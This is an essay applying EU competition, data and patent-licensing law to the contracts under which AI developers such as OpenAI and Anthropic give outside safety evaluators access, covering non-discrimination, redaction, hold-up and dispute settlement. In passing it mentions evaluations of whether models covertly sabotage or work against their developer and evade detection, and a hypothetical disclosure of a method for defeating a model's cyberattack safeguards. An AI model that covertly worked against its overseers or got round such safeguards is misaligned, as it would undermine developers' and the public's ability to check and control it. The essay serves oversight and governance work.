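In EU competition law, Article 102(c) forbids a dominant firm from applying unequal terms to equivalent transactions if this puts a trading partner at a competitive disadvantage. In *MEO* (2018), a Portuguese pay-television company complained that GDA, an organisation that collects fees for performers, had charged it more than its competitor NOS. The Court of Justice held that a higher fee does not by itself break the law. The authorities must consider all the circumstances, including the size of the difference, how long it lasted and the parties' bargaining power, and decide whether the higher fee could distort competition between the two customers. They need not prove a measurable loss, but a fee that makes up a small part of a company's costs may not distort competition.

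This test fits evaluators badly. Suppose a developer gives one nonprofit four months to look for a flaw and another six weeks to look for the same flaw. The second may miss it, but it gives its reports away, so it has no customers to lose to the first. Most of the harm falls on people who rely on the model or could suffer from its misuse, and that harm does not count under *MEO*.

The Court also observed that a supplier usually gains nothing by driving out a customer it does not compete with. That is reasonable for television fees but misleading here, because a developer can gain from weakening an evaluator that criticizes it, even if the two do not compete. *MEO* would fit better if two commercial auditors were bidding for the same clients and the developer gave only one early access to every new model. Even then, the other auditor would have to show that the developer was dominant.

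### Who has to show what

An evaluator cannot complain about unequal terms without knowing what terms others received. Article 8 of the EU's Data Act deals with this problem. A data holder may not discriminate between comparable categories of recipients, including its own affiliates. If a recipient thinks its terms are discriminatory and makes a reasoned request, the holder must supply information, without undue delay, showing that they are not. The recipient therefore needs grounds for suspicion but does not have to prove discrimination first.

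This rule would be particularly useful for evaluators, because their contract terms are rarely public. An access contract could give the developer five business days to answer a reasoned request. If the answer involved another evaluator's secrets, an independent lawyer could read both contracts and report only whether they supported the developer's explanation.

EU financial law also requires openness before a dispute begins. Clearing houses stand between the buyers and sellers of financial contracts and pay out if one side defaults. Many smaller firms can use them only through a large bank. Since 2021, these banks have had to offer this service on fair, reasonable, non-discriminatory and transparent terms, and to publish information about those terms. A developer could likewise publish its standard contract for evaluators and list any departures from it, with reasons. This would hardly help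 a rival, since terms such as the length of an evaluation or the procedure for disputes reveal nothing about how the model works.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published such lists, but the announcements from October and November 2026 allow a partial comparison. The table's entries for METR's work at Anthropic come from METR's account of the assessment it published in November, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). A dash means the table has no entry, though the contract may still cover the point.

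| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Risk assessments, including how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
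| Models covered | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's own risk team | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Relevant checkpoints from that run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only | Model internals |
| Duration | 11 weeks for the assessment published in November | Four months | – | Six weeks | – |
| Staff approval | – | – | – | OpenAI approves the embedded staff | – |
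| Payment | None, but free tokens | – | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing | – |
| Redaction | Any non-public information, in the November assessment | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Delay | – | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI may request one |
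| Internal-only models | METR published conclusions about internal progress | Apollo plans a report that covers internal deployment | – | Transluce may not publish results | – |
| Who hears disputes | – | OpenAI's general procedure | OpenAI's general procedure | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a board committee | OpenAI's general procedure |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well on tasks. An internal-only model is one the developer uses but has not released.

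METR writes that Anthropic "had rights to redact any non-public information in this post". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a narrower power, to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, in the arrangement that Anthropic announced in October. The difference matters because almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public.

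According to Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI can request redactions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as essential to the pilot. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but "OpenAI decides whether we get it". Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

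OpenAI says METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings as the work progresses.

### Differences that follow from the task

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a September document in which OpenAI expects several evaluators to examine different parts of its safety cases according to their expertise. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so it needs access to model internals. Transluce is judging existing tests, so it needs the tests and their transcripts. It has permission to review both, along with documents from OpenAI's safety cases.

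The task also explains much of the difference in duration. Apollo will follow possible sabotage through training, testing and internal use, which probably takes longer than reviewing a selection of tests. Transluce's six weeks are a first stage, and the two organisations intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access. They have not settled the details, so the intention should count for little until they do.

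Counting weeks is a crude way to compare evaluators' access, and the right comparison is whether each evaluator has enough time for its own question. METR's assessment at Anthropic lasted 11 weeks, but Bot Mutiny reports that the staff involved were equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. That makes roughly six months of one person's work, compared with 24 months for Apollo's team at OpenAI. METR still held about 15 interviews, examined internal figures on computing, staff numbers and the use of AI, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

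OpenAI doesn't need to explain why it pays only some evaluators if it offered to pay all of them and the rest declined. It would need to explain the difference if it covered Transluce's computing costs but charged a similar nonprofit for the same test.

Goodfire may not belong in the comparison. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like a contract job for OpenAI, and the choice of audience supports this. A consultant who helps a company fix its training does not need the same publication rights as an evaluator who tells the public whether the company is safe. But if Goodfire is a consultant, OpenAI should not count it as an independent check under the White House Accord unless it also publishes conclusions that OpenAI does not control.

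### Differences that need a reason

OpenAI does not allow Transluce to publish results about internal-only models, yet Apollo plans to report on how models behave in internal use. OpenAI may have a good reason for treating them differently. Apollo might be able to report that it found no attempted sabotage without describing any particular model, whereas Transluce's results might reveal how well an unreleased product performs. If so, OpenAI could let Transluce publish conclusions without model names or scores. If the same ban applies to Apollo, there is no discrimination, but Apollo may be able to report little about internal use.

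The ban also resembles OpenAI's earlier practice. In the excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, an evaluator needed written approval before publishing anything, and an unreleased model's output counted as confidential. Transluce now has editorial control over its report, apart from the restrictions on redacted material and internal-only models. An evaluator still working under the 2025 wording would have worse terms than Transluce. Under the *Unwired Planet* approach, it could not automatically claim Transluce's better terms, but it should at least be able to ask OpenAI why the approval clause is still necessary for it and not for Transluce.

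The difference between the redaction clauses is harder to justify. Apollo's terms prohibit redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but Transluce's published terms contain no such limit. Transluce's task doesn't explain the difference, since an unfavourable finding about a company's tests is no more confidential than one about its models. OpenAI may intend to treat the two evaluators alike, and if so, it would lose nothing by adding the same limit to Transluce's contract.

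Access to employees also varies. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. This restriction could make sense for a team that only analyses transcripts. But OpenAI's document says evaluators should find out whether staff followed the conditions of a safety case, which written records may not show. An evaluator with that task who cannot interview anyone has a strong claim to the same access as those who can.

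Anthropic also has to explain why its other evaluators receive less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. These evaluators include SecureBio, which developed a test of models' knowledge of virology, and the consulting firm Accenture. A virology evaluator may not need to read about training schedules, and its detailed results could help someone make a weapon. Those reasons are specific to SecureBio's subject, so Anthropic needs a different reason if it wants to restrict what Accenture publishes about, say, Anthropic's internal controls.

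### Comparing one developer with another

The duty not to discriminate compares how one provider treats different customers, so METR's having broader access at Anthropic than at OpenAI does not mean that OpenAI discriminates against METR. Similarly, Ericsson did not break its promise not to discriminate whenever Nokia offered TCL a lower royalty. A rival's terms can still help show what is reasonable. If Anthropic can host six METR staff with access to its internal tools, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that such access is impracticable, unless its systems differ in some relevant way.

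There is also evidence that developers can accept common terms. In February and March 2026, METR used the same process to assess risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reports that, except where noted, the companies made no further redactions important to its conclusions.

In the autumn assessment, by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment's subject may explain the redactions, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be more useful to a rival than many details of how it controls its agents. Even so, identical contracts can produce very unequal reports. A reviewer checking for discrimination should compare how often and why each developer uses a power, as well as the wording of the clause that grants it.

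It would be easier to test whether terms discriminate if every evaluator published its requests, as Transluce has promised to do. Suppose two evaluators each make 20 requests, and the developer grants 18 of the first's and nine of the second's. That difference is worth asking about, but it doesn't prove unfair treatment, since the second evaluator may have asked for more dangerous material. Requests for the same checkpoint or document would be much better evidence. If the developer gave a checkpoint to one evaluator and refused it to the other, it should have to point to a difference in their tasks or security.

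### Employee-like access and the BT precedent

All of these tests compare one outsider with another, so a developer could pass them by treating every evaluator equally badly. Sam Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" set a more demanding standard by comparing evaluators with OpenAI's own staff. British telecoms regulation has used a similar standard for two decades.

BT owned the lines into most British homes and also sold phone and broadband services over them. Competitors such as Sky had to rent the lines, and they complained that BT's own retail business received better service. In 2005, BT avoided a full competition inquiry by giving legally binding undertakings to Ofcom, the telecoms regulator. It put the lines into a separate division called Openreach and accepted a rule known as equivalence of inputs. The rule required Openreach to supply the products it covered to BT's retail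 business and outside companies at the same price, on the same timescale and through the same systems, with no difference in the products themselves.

The requirement to use the same systems gave BT a reason to make them work. If Openreach's ordering software lost one order in ten, BT's own retail business would lose orders too. A weaker rule, equivalence of outputs, lets a provider use separate systems if outsiders get a comparable result. It is cheaper to introduce, but a regulator has to keep checking whether the results are comparable.

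Six days after Altman's pledge of 12 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories, among them Transluce's chief executive, work for organisations that would gain from better access, so the letter is partly a negotiating position, but it is much more precise than the pledge.

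The letter asks for access equivalent to that of a developer's "highly privileged employees", which it defines as senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments. Evaluators would use the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as these staff, and could speak candidly to relevant staff one to one. The developer could withhold sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Evaluators could publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. They would also be protected against retaliation.

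A standard that promises evaluators access "like an employee's" must specify which employee, because access varies by job. An accountant at OpenAI, for example, presumably cannot inspect an unreleased model. Equivalence of inputs avoids this problem because BT's retail business and Sky needed the same lines for the same purpose. An evaluator's closest counterpart in an AI company is the team that assesses risk, since both try to answer many of the same questions.

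### Applying the test to the two programmes

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to treating outside and internal evaluators equally. 春夏冬 reports that METR's six staff can use internal tools and systems to almost the same extent as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic has supplied company hardware and a place to work.

OpenAI's pilot does not meet the standard. Its evaluators work with selected models and records, and OpenAI decides whether to grant more. According to Von Arx, none of them has access to the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not an approved contact approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, whereas an internal risk assessor could presumably reply directly.

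OpenAI has given several reasons. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside evaluators, said these evaluators are receiving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to "key, relevant and timely safety claims". The company also pointed to the lack of standards for embedded evaluation. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally.

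Limiting each evaluator to certain claims is a sensible way to divide the work. It justifies keeping Goodfire out of records unrelated to training, which an internal specialist might not see either, but not the approved list of staff. If Apollo is examining whether models attempted sabotage during internal use, the engineer who noticed something odd may be someone OpenAI never thought to include. That engineer may also hesitate to speak if the company will hear about the conversation first. OpenAI could protect its secrets with less interference by telling all staff which subjects are off limits and letting them discuss everything else with evaluators.

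The lack of standards was a better excuse in September than it is now, because the open letter has supplied a standard and Anthropic already follows much of it. A new programme can reasonably start small if the developer calls it a pilot and gives a date for the next stage. Altman did neither when he made his pledge.

For Slack, equivalence of outputs could be enough. Slack messages may include customers' data, details of medical leave and legal advice, which an evaluator doesn't need to read. OpenAI could provide a searchable copy of the channels about training, monitoring and safety decisions, without those messages. An independent person could check that OpenAI had not also removed relevant messages, such as an argument about whether to delay a launch.

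### Writing equivalence into a contract

A contract could promise evaluators the same models, tools, records and staff contacts as the developer's own risk-assessment team, for the agreed task and within the same time. The developer would list and explain any exceptions. BT's undertakings similarly allowed only trivial differences unless Ofcom agreed to others in writing. For evaluators, an independent reviewer would have to take Ofcom's place.

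The contract should also require the developer to measure delays. Suppose its own team normally receives a new checkpoint within four hours, while an evaluator waits three working days. If the evaluator needs five checkpoints one after another, it spends 15 of its 20 days waiting, even though the developer grants every request. A monthly record of the typical waiting time for each group would show this gap. Evaluators' requests may take slightly longer because of security checks, but the developer should be able to say how much longer and why.

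Evaluators should not have the same publication terms as employees. Employees normally sign confidentiality agreements that bar them from publishing what they find, so an evaluator with the same rights could not publish either. Publication terms therefore need their own clause, and the fair comparison is with the terms other evaluators get.

Equivalence also does not help if the developer restricts its own risk team's access. If that team sees a model only a week before launch, an evaluator with equal access will too. A contract that promises equivalence therefore still needs the minimum access schedule, so that the evaluator receives whichever of the two is better.

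## Preventing hold-up by developers and by evaluators

Even when a contract promises good access, an evaluator can be in a weak position once work begins. By then it has turned down other projects and announced the assessment, while the developer still decides how fast to answer each request. The side that loses less by waiting can demand more than it could have obtained at the start. Patent courts have tried to remove this advantage by setting out what each side must do and in what order. Applying their procedure to evaluators is an inference from patent cases.

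### The steps in *Huawei v ZTE*

Huawei owned a patent essential to 4G and had promised ETSI that it would license on FRAND terms. ZTE sold equipment in Germany that used the patent. The two companies negotiated for several months without agreeing, and in 2011 Huawei asked a court in Düsseldorf to stop ZTE's sales. If courts granted such orders automatically, patent owners could easily hold up manufacturers, but if courts never granted them, manufacturers could hold out for years.

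In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice set out a sequence of steps to address hold-up. A patent owner in a dominant position that follows them can seek an order against a manufacturer that does not.

1. The owner notifies the manufacturer, naming the patent and explaining how the manufacturer infringes it.
2. The manufacturer states that it is willing to take a licence on FRAND terms.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer that includes the royalty and how it calculated it.
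4. The manufacturer responds diligently. If it rejects the offer, it promptly makes a specific counter-offer in writing, also on FRAND terms.
5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, a manufacturer already using the patent provides security for payment, such as a bank guarantee, that also covers past use.

The two sides can then agree to let an independent third party set the royalty. Meanwhile, the manufacturer may keep disputing that the patent is valid or essential.

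The Court did not say how many days "promptly" allows. Haier, a Chinese manufacturer, took about a year to answer a notice from the patent owner Sisvel. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2020 that Haier had not been a willing licensee, but by then the patent had expired.

An evaluator has nothing to test until the developer acts, so delay helps the developer, especially if a launch is approaching. In patent licensing, delay usually helps the phone maker seeking a license, because it can use the invention while it negotiates. Deadlines in AI evaluation should therefore fall mainly on the developer. An evaluator could start the process by naming the claim it wants to check and the test it plans to run. The developer would have five business days to make a complete written offer, including the publication terms, and the evaluator would have another five to accept or make a counter-offer.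 If they still disagreed, access would begin for everything they had agreed on.

### Access first, terms later

English courts have developed a similar solution, the interim licence, which lets a manufacturer use the patents while a court sets the final terms. In *Panasonic v Xiaomi* (2024), both companies had agreed to accept whatever worldwide licence the English court set, yet Panasonic kept seeking orders in other European courts to stop Xiaomi's sales. A majority of the Court of Appeal declared that a willing patent owner would grant Xiaomi a licence until the English court had decided.

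In *Acer and Asus v Nokia*, which the Court of Appeal decided in May 2026, Acer and Asus wanted interim licences to Nokia's patents. Nokia instead offered an "adjustable licence", which would begin at once and whose price an arbitrator would later set and correct. D Young & Co explains that the court considered such a licence capable of acceptance and, in principle, enough to meet a patent owner's duty to offer FRAND terms. The court did not decide when an offer that depends on arbitration is itself FRAND. Arbitration is supposed to be voluntary, but a manufacturer that refuses it may look unwilling to take a licence at all.

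An adjustable contract would suit disputes over what a developer charges an evaluator for access. If the developer asks for $100,000 and the evaluator thinks $60,000 is fair, the evaluator can pay $60,000, deposit the other $40,000 with a third party and start work immediately. If an arbitrator later sets the charge at $75,000, the developer receives $15,000 of the deposit and the evaluator gets $25,000 back.

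Developers and evaluators should agree on security conditions and publication rules before access begins, because disclosure cannot be undone once an evaluator has read a trade secret or newspapers have covered a report. If they disagree over one sensitive document, the evaluator can start with the other material.

The doubt about arbitration also applies to evaluators. A contract that can be adjusted later is fair only if the person who adjusts it is independent. Otherwise, a developer could offer immediate access on the condition that its own executives settle any later dispute, then accuse an evaluator that declines of being unreasonable.

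### How often hold-up happens

Economists and lawyers disagree about whether patent hold-up is common or mostly theoretical. Mark Lemley and Carl Shapiro's *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (2007) sets out the theory that the threat of a court order lets the owner of one minor patent charge far more than the invention is worth.

Some court and regulatory cases fit the theory. Motorola asked Microsoft for royalties hundreds of times the rates the judge set. In 2014 the European Commission found that Motorola had abused its position against Apple by enforcing a German sales ban even though Apple had agreed to let a German court set the royalty. Under threat of the ban, Apple had also given up its right to challenge some of Motorola's patents. *The Smartphone Royalty Stack* (Armstrong, Mueller and Syrett, 2014) added up royalties across the industry and estimated that they could exceed $120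 on a $400 phone.

The best evidence against widespread hold-up comes from prices. Widespread hold-up should make products that depend on standards more expensive or slow their improvement. Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Ross Levine found in 2015 that, after allowing for better quality, the prices of such products had fallen faster than those of comparable products. Galetovic and Haber, with Lew Zaretzki, later estimated that phone makers paid a little over 3% of the value of their phones in royalties, compared with the 30% implied by the $120 figure.

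Neither kind of evidence settles the matter. Cases that reach court are unusually bitter, and Armstrong and colleagues counted what owners might charge, which can be much more than they collect. But prices could have fallen even faster without hold-up, and royalty totals can leave out the value of patents that companies exchange. Most plausibly, hold-up is a real tactic but has not crippled the phone industry.

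This gives evaluators little reassurance. Hold-up may have stayed limited in the phone industry because phone makers have lawyers, patents of their own to bargain with, and courts that will hear their complaints. Most evaluators have none of these. The effect on evaluators would also be harder to measure than an excessive royalty, which appears in the accounts, because there is no record of a paragraph that an evaluator decided not to write.

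### Future invitations

Even without a threat from the developer, an evaluator may fear that anything less than a glowing report will cost it future access. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, cannot deal with this pressure, and no specific question in its checklist would reveal it.

A multi-year appointment would help more than a longer checklist, which every evaluator that wants further access would have to answer the same way. The developer could appoint an evaluator for three years and guarantee it two assessments a year, so that a harsh first report could not cause it to lose the other five. However, the evaluator would start worrying about renewal as the third year approached. A single non-renewable term would solve this, perhaps with a two-year gap before the evaluator could apply again. The developer would then lose an experienced evaluator every three years,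 so two evaluators should serve overlapping terms.

Evaluators also need protection against early dismissal. EU financial audit rules let a company dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include disagreements over accounting treatment or audit procedures. In the United States, a listed company that changes its auditor must disclose certain recent disagreements, and the former auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. An access contract could combine the two approaches by forbidding termination over findings and letting both sides publish their reasons if the contract ends early.

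A developer could get round the ban by using a pretext, such as a minor breach of its security rules. An independent person should therefore confirm the grounds for a termination before it takes effect, while the developer keeps its emergency power to suspend an account. The developer might also keep the evaluator but assign it trivial work. Guaranteeing a number of assessments does not prevent this, so the contract should let the evaluator choose the subject of at least one assessment a year.

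A developer can also reward an evaluator by buying it. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but the sale would have brought its owners far more money than any evaluation contract could. The contract should bar talks about buying the evaluator during the appointment and for a year afterwards.

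### The release date and requests for more access

Developers set the release date, so they can win an argument about access by letting it continue. An evaluator that asks for a second checkpoint ten days before launch may have to choose between accepting a refusal and publishing too late to matter.

Fixed deadlines for developers to respond to evaluators' requests help if missing one has a consequence. Adding the lost days to the evaluation is enough unless a launch is close, because testing done after the launch comes too late to inform the decision to release the model. Giving the evaluator a veto over the launch would solve that problem but let the evaluator hold up the developer. A milder rule would let the developer launch on time but forbid it from describing the model as independently evaluated until the evaluator had finished. The developer would also have to publish the evaluator's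 list of unanswered requests on launch day.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI already includes a right to publish refusals, which does OpenAI no harm if the refusals are reasonable. But a reader may not understand why a missing checkpoint matters, and the evaluator's report may appear months after the decision it could have influenced. A running list of refusals, published every two weeks, would put pressure on the developer while it could still change its decision. Entries might have to be vague, for instance "a checkpoint from the middle of training", to avoid revealing secrets.

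### The narrowing of Apollo's pilot

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI shows how a dispute about access can begin after both sides have announced an agreement. OpenAI's November announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, said Apollo would assess four claims in two stages. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers who could explain them.

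In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued. The safety group Nightingale judged that the access offered was less than the announcement had promised and too little to assess Apollo's four claims.

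The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Chen used the word "initial", so OpenAI may have been describing the first stage and Meinke the whole project. But the announcement promised "models", plural, for the first stage alone, which is hard to reconcile with one part of one model's training. OpenAI can reply that the announcement said "selected" and did not promise a number.

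Whoever is right, Apollo was in a weak position because it had committed six people for four months, and told the public about it, while OpenAI was still deciding what they would see. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before the pilot was announced, had warned that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions. Apollo may have accepted anyway because some access was better than none, which is an understandable choice and a usual one for a party with no alternative.

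Apollo did have one source of leverage, its right to publicly explain the limits of its work. Meinke's statement brought the dispute into the press within a month of the announcement. OpenAI's complaint about an "attempt to influence decision making" shows why such a right needs protection. The contract should state that the evaluator may use it during talks, and that the developer may not respond by reducing access. The parties should also attach a list of the models, records and staff for each stage to the contract before anyone announces the project. OpenAI and Apollo could have used such a list to settle their disagreement.

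### What employees may tell evaluators

Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees, whom the developer can dismiss. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of passing secrets to an outside safety group. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it investigated first, found a "significant breach of trust", and did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI also sent its staff a memo about the matter.

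The researchers dispute this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, when, the letter says, OpenAI was still writing its policies. Mikita Balesni had been talking with people at other companies about limits on models whose reasoning is hard to monitor. He says board members and senior executives knew of this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Jasmine Wang had permission to use an executive's mailbox for recruiting and asked for the access to end. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

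Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the dispute. The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI did not end the work, and it included METR in its programme six weeks later. The access was narrower than Altman had promised, but no public evidence connects that to the dismissals.

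Even if OpenAI was right, the case matters to a drafter because an engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs may answer an evaluator's questions as briefly as possible. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and an access contract could require this. It would list the subjects staff may discuss and the person to ask when in doubt, and would forbid the developer from punishing anyone who followed the list. The developer could still dismiss an employee who deliberately leaked other secrets. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report to public authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report to an outside evaluator.

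Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule guards against publishing errors, since an employee can be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true and damaging statement out of the report by declining to attest to it, if Apollo cannot establish it independently. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it may not report what the employee said.

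A stronger rule would give the developer five business days to confirm, correct or deny the statement in writing. If it did none of these, the evaluator could publish the statement as unconfirmed, without naming the employee and subject to the usual redactions. The developer could then suppress a true statement only by falsely denying it, which is riskier than staying silent. In a small team, colleagues might still guess who had spoken, so the evaluator may sometimes have to leave the statement out to protect the employee.

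### Redaction and publication

The right to approve a report gives a developer the most power over an evaluator, because the developer can delay the report without ever refusing it. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could fine-tune its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous purposes. METR disclosed at the top of its report that a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. OpenAI also set guidelines for which recommendations were in scope. METR made 17 recommendations, and the clause did not prevent it from publishing the report. But an evaluator working under such a clause knows that the developer could leave a draft it dislikes unanswered for months.

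The first remedy is to treat silence as consent. If the developer has not asked for a specific change within ten business days, the evaluator may publish.

The contract can also list the permitted grounds for redaction, which might include customers' data, unfixed security flaws, instructions that would help someone build a weapon, and trade secrets. Such a list is less useful than it seems, because the trade-secret ground could cover most of a report about how a company trains its models. It would probably cover Anthropic's reason for its redactions in METR's autumn assessment, which was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. The contract should therefore also require the smallest redaction that protects the secret. If a report states that the computing spent on one kind of training grew 3.7-fold in six months, the developer could replace the figure with "more than doubled"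 but could not delete the sentence. The report should visibly mark each cut and give the ground for it.

Developers also want time to repair what an evaluator finds. Constantin notes that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, which is reasonable if the time is limited. A well-known model from software security is Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software. It normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes even if the flaw remains. Before Project Zero and others adopted such deadlines, a company could delay disclosure indefinitely by not finishing the repair.

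Ninety days would be a long wait for a model that may be obsolete in six months, and some flaws, such as a tendency to deceive, may have no quick repair. An evaluator could publish its conclusion after 30 days and wait until day 90 to publish the details that would let someone exploit the flaw. For example, it might report on day 30 that it can reliably defeat the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, and describe the method on day 90.

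### When the evaluator has the advantage

Auditors gain bargaining power once the law requires an audit, as Illinois will from 2028, because few organisations may be able to do one. An auditor that agreed in January to do the work for $1 million could ask for $3 million for the same work in November. If the report is due in December and a replacement would need four months to learn the developer's systems, the developer could not switch auditors in time.

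There seems to be no documented case of an AI evaluator holding up a developer. But a shortage of evaluators can by itself cause serious delay, as it did for European makers of medical devices. Stricter EU rules required them to obtain new certificates from notified bodies, private organisations that national authorities designate to check products. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed more than 8,000 applications and received fewer than 2,000 certificates. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines, for some devices to the end of 2028, but only for manufacturers that applied and signed an agreement with a notified body in time.

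Two features of that system would also work well for AI audits. The EU requires notified bodies to publish their standard fees, which makes a sudden increase easier to spot. The conditional extension distinguishes manufacturers waiting in a queue from those that never applied. A regulator could likewise extend a developer's deadline if the developer had engaged an auditor at least six months before it and provided everything the access schedule required. The second condition would prevent a developer from getting an extension by withholding access.

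The contract can fix the fee, a day rate for extra work, and the report date in advance. It should also bar the auditor from making its signature depend on any demand that could not change a finding. An auditor may reasonably refuse to sign until the developer repairs a monitoring system, because the repair would change the conclusion, but it may not demand that the developer buy its software or support a bill in Congress.

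None of this should force an evaluator to reach a conclusion. An evaluator that cannot decline will sometimes have to vouch for a model it does not understand. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A developer facing a legal deadline might regard such a decision as hold-up. If the developer supplied the agreed access, a statement from the evaluator explaining why it could not reach a conclusion should satisfy the developer's duty to obtain an audit. The regulator would then decide what to do about the uncertainty.

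Long appointments make hold-up by evaluators worse, because an evaluator with three guaranteed years is harder to replace as well as harder to intimidate. Overlapping terms help with this too, because the second evaluator already knows the systems and could take over the audit if the first made unreasonable demands. But developers may be tempted to replace a demanding evaluator with a lenient one, so an independent person should approve the switch.

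### Who settles the dispute

Most of these remedies need someone to apply them. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive Transluce's findings without redactions.

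Under Article 10 of the EU's Data Act, companies that disagree over FRAND terms for data can use a dispute settlement body that a member state has certified as impartial and expert.

| | OpenAI's procedure for Transluce | Data Act, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI's staff and executives, then a committee of its nonprofit's board | A certified body independent of both sides |
| Deadline | None in the published terms | 90 days from the request |
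| Reasons | No published duty to give them | Written decision with reasons |
| Costs | Not stated | A data holder that loses pays the body's fees and the other side's reasonable expenses; a recipient that loses normally does not pay the holder's |
| Effect | Not stated | Binding only if both sides agreed to that beforehand |

OpenAI's committee can see secrets that OpenAI would not send to an outsider. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorney general of Delaware in 2025, it can also halt the release of a model, which no arbitrator could do. But its members sit on the board of an organisation that owns a large part of the company, so it is not neutral between OpenAI and an evaluator. The committee is better suited to acting on a dangerous finding than to deciding whether OpenAI may redact it.

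The Data Act's rule on costs would particularly help evaluators. A small nonprofit may drop a good complaint because losing could cost it $200,000 in the developer's legal fees. Under Article 10, it would not owe those fees unless it manifestly acted in bad faith, an exception that also discourages evaluators from filing abusive complaints. However, the 90-day deadline is too long for an evaluator, and a decision that is binding only by consent is worth little if the developer can withhold consent after the dispute begins.

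An access contract could appoint a referee before work starts and make the referee's decisions binding from the outset. The referee might be a retired judge with a technical expert, neither of whom has worked for the developer or evaluator in the past four years. Both would accept confidentiality duties and security checks in advance so that they could read a disputed document the same day. Two business days should be enough to rule on a request for access, and five to rule on a redaction. In the meantime, the evaluator could publish everything except the disputed passages.

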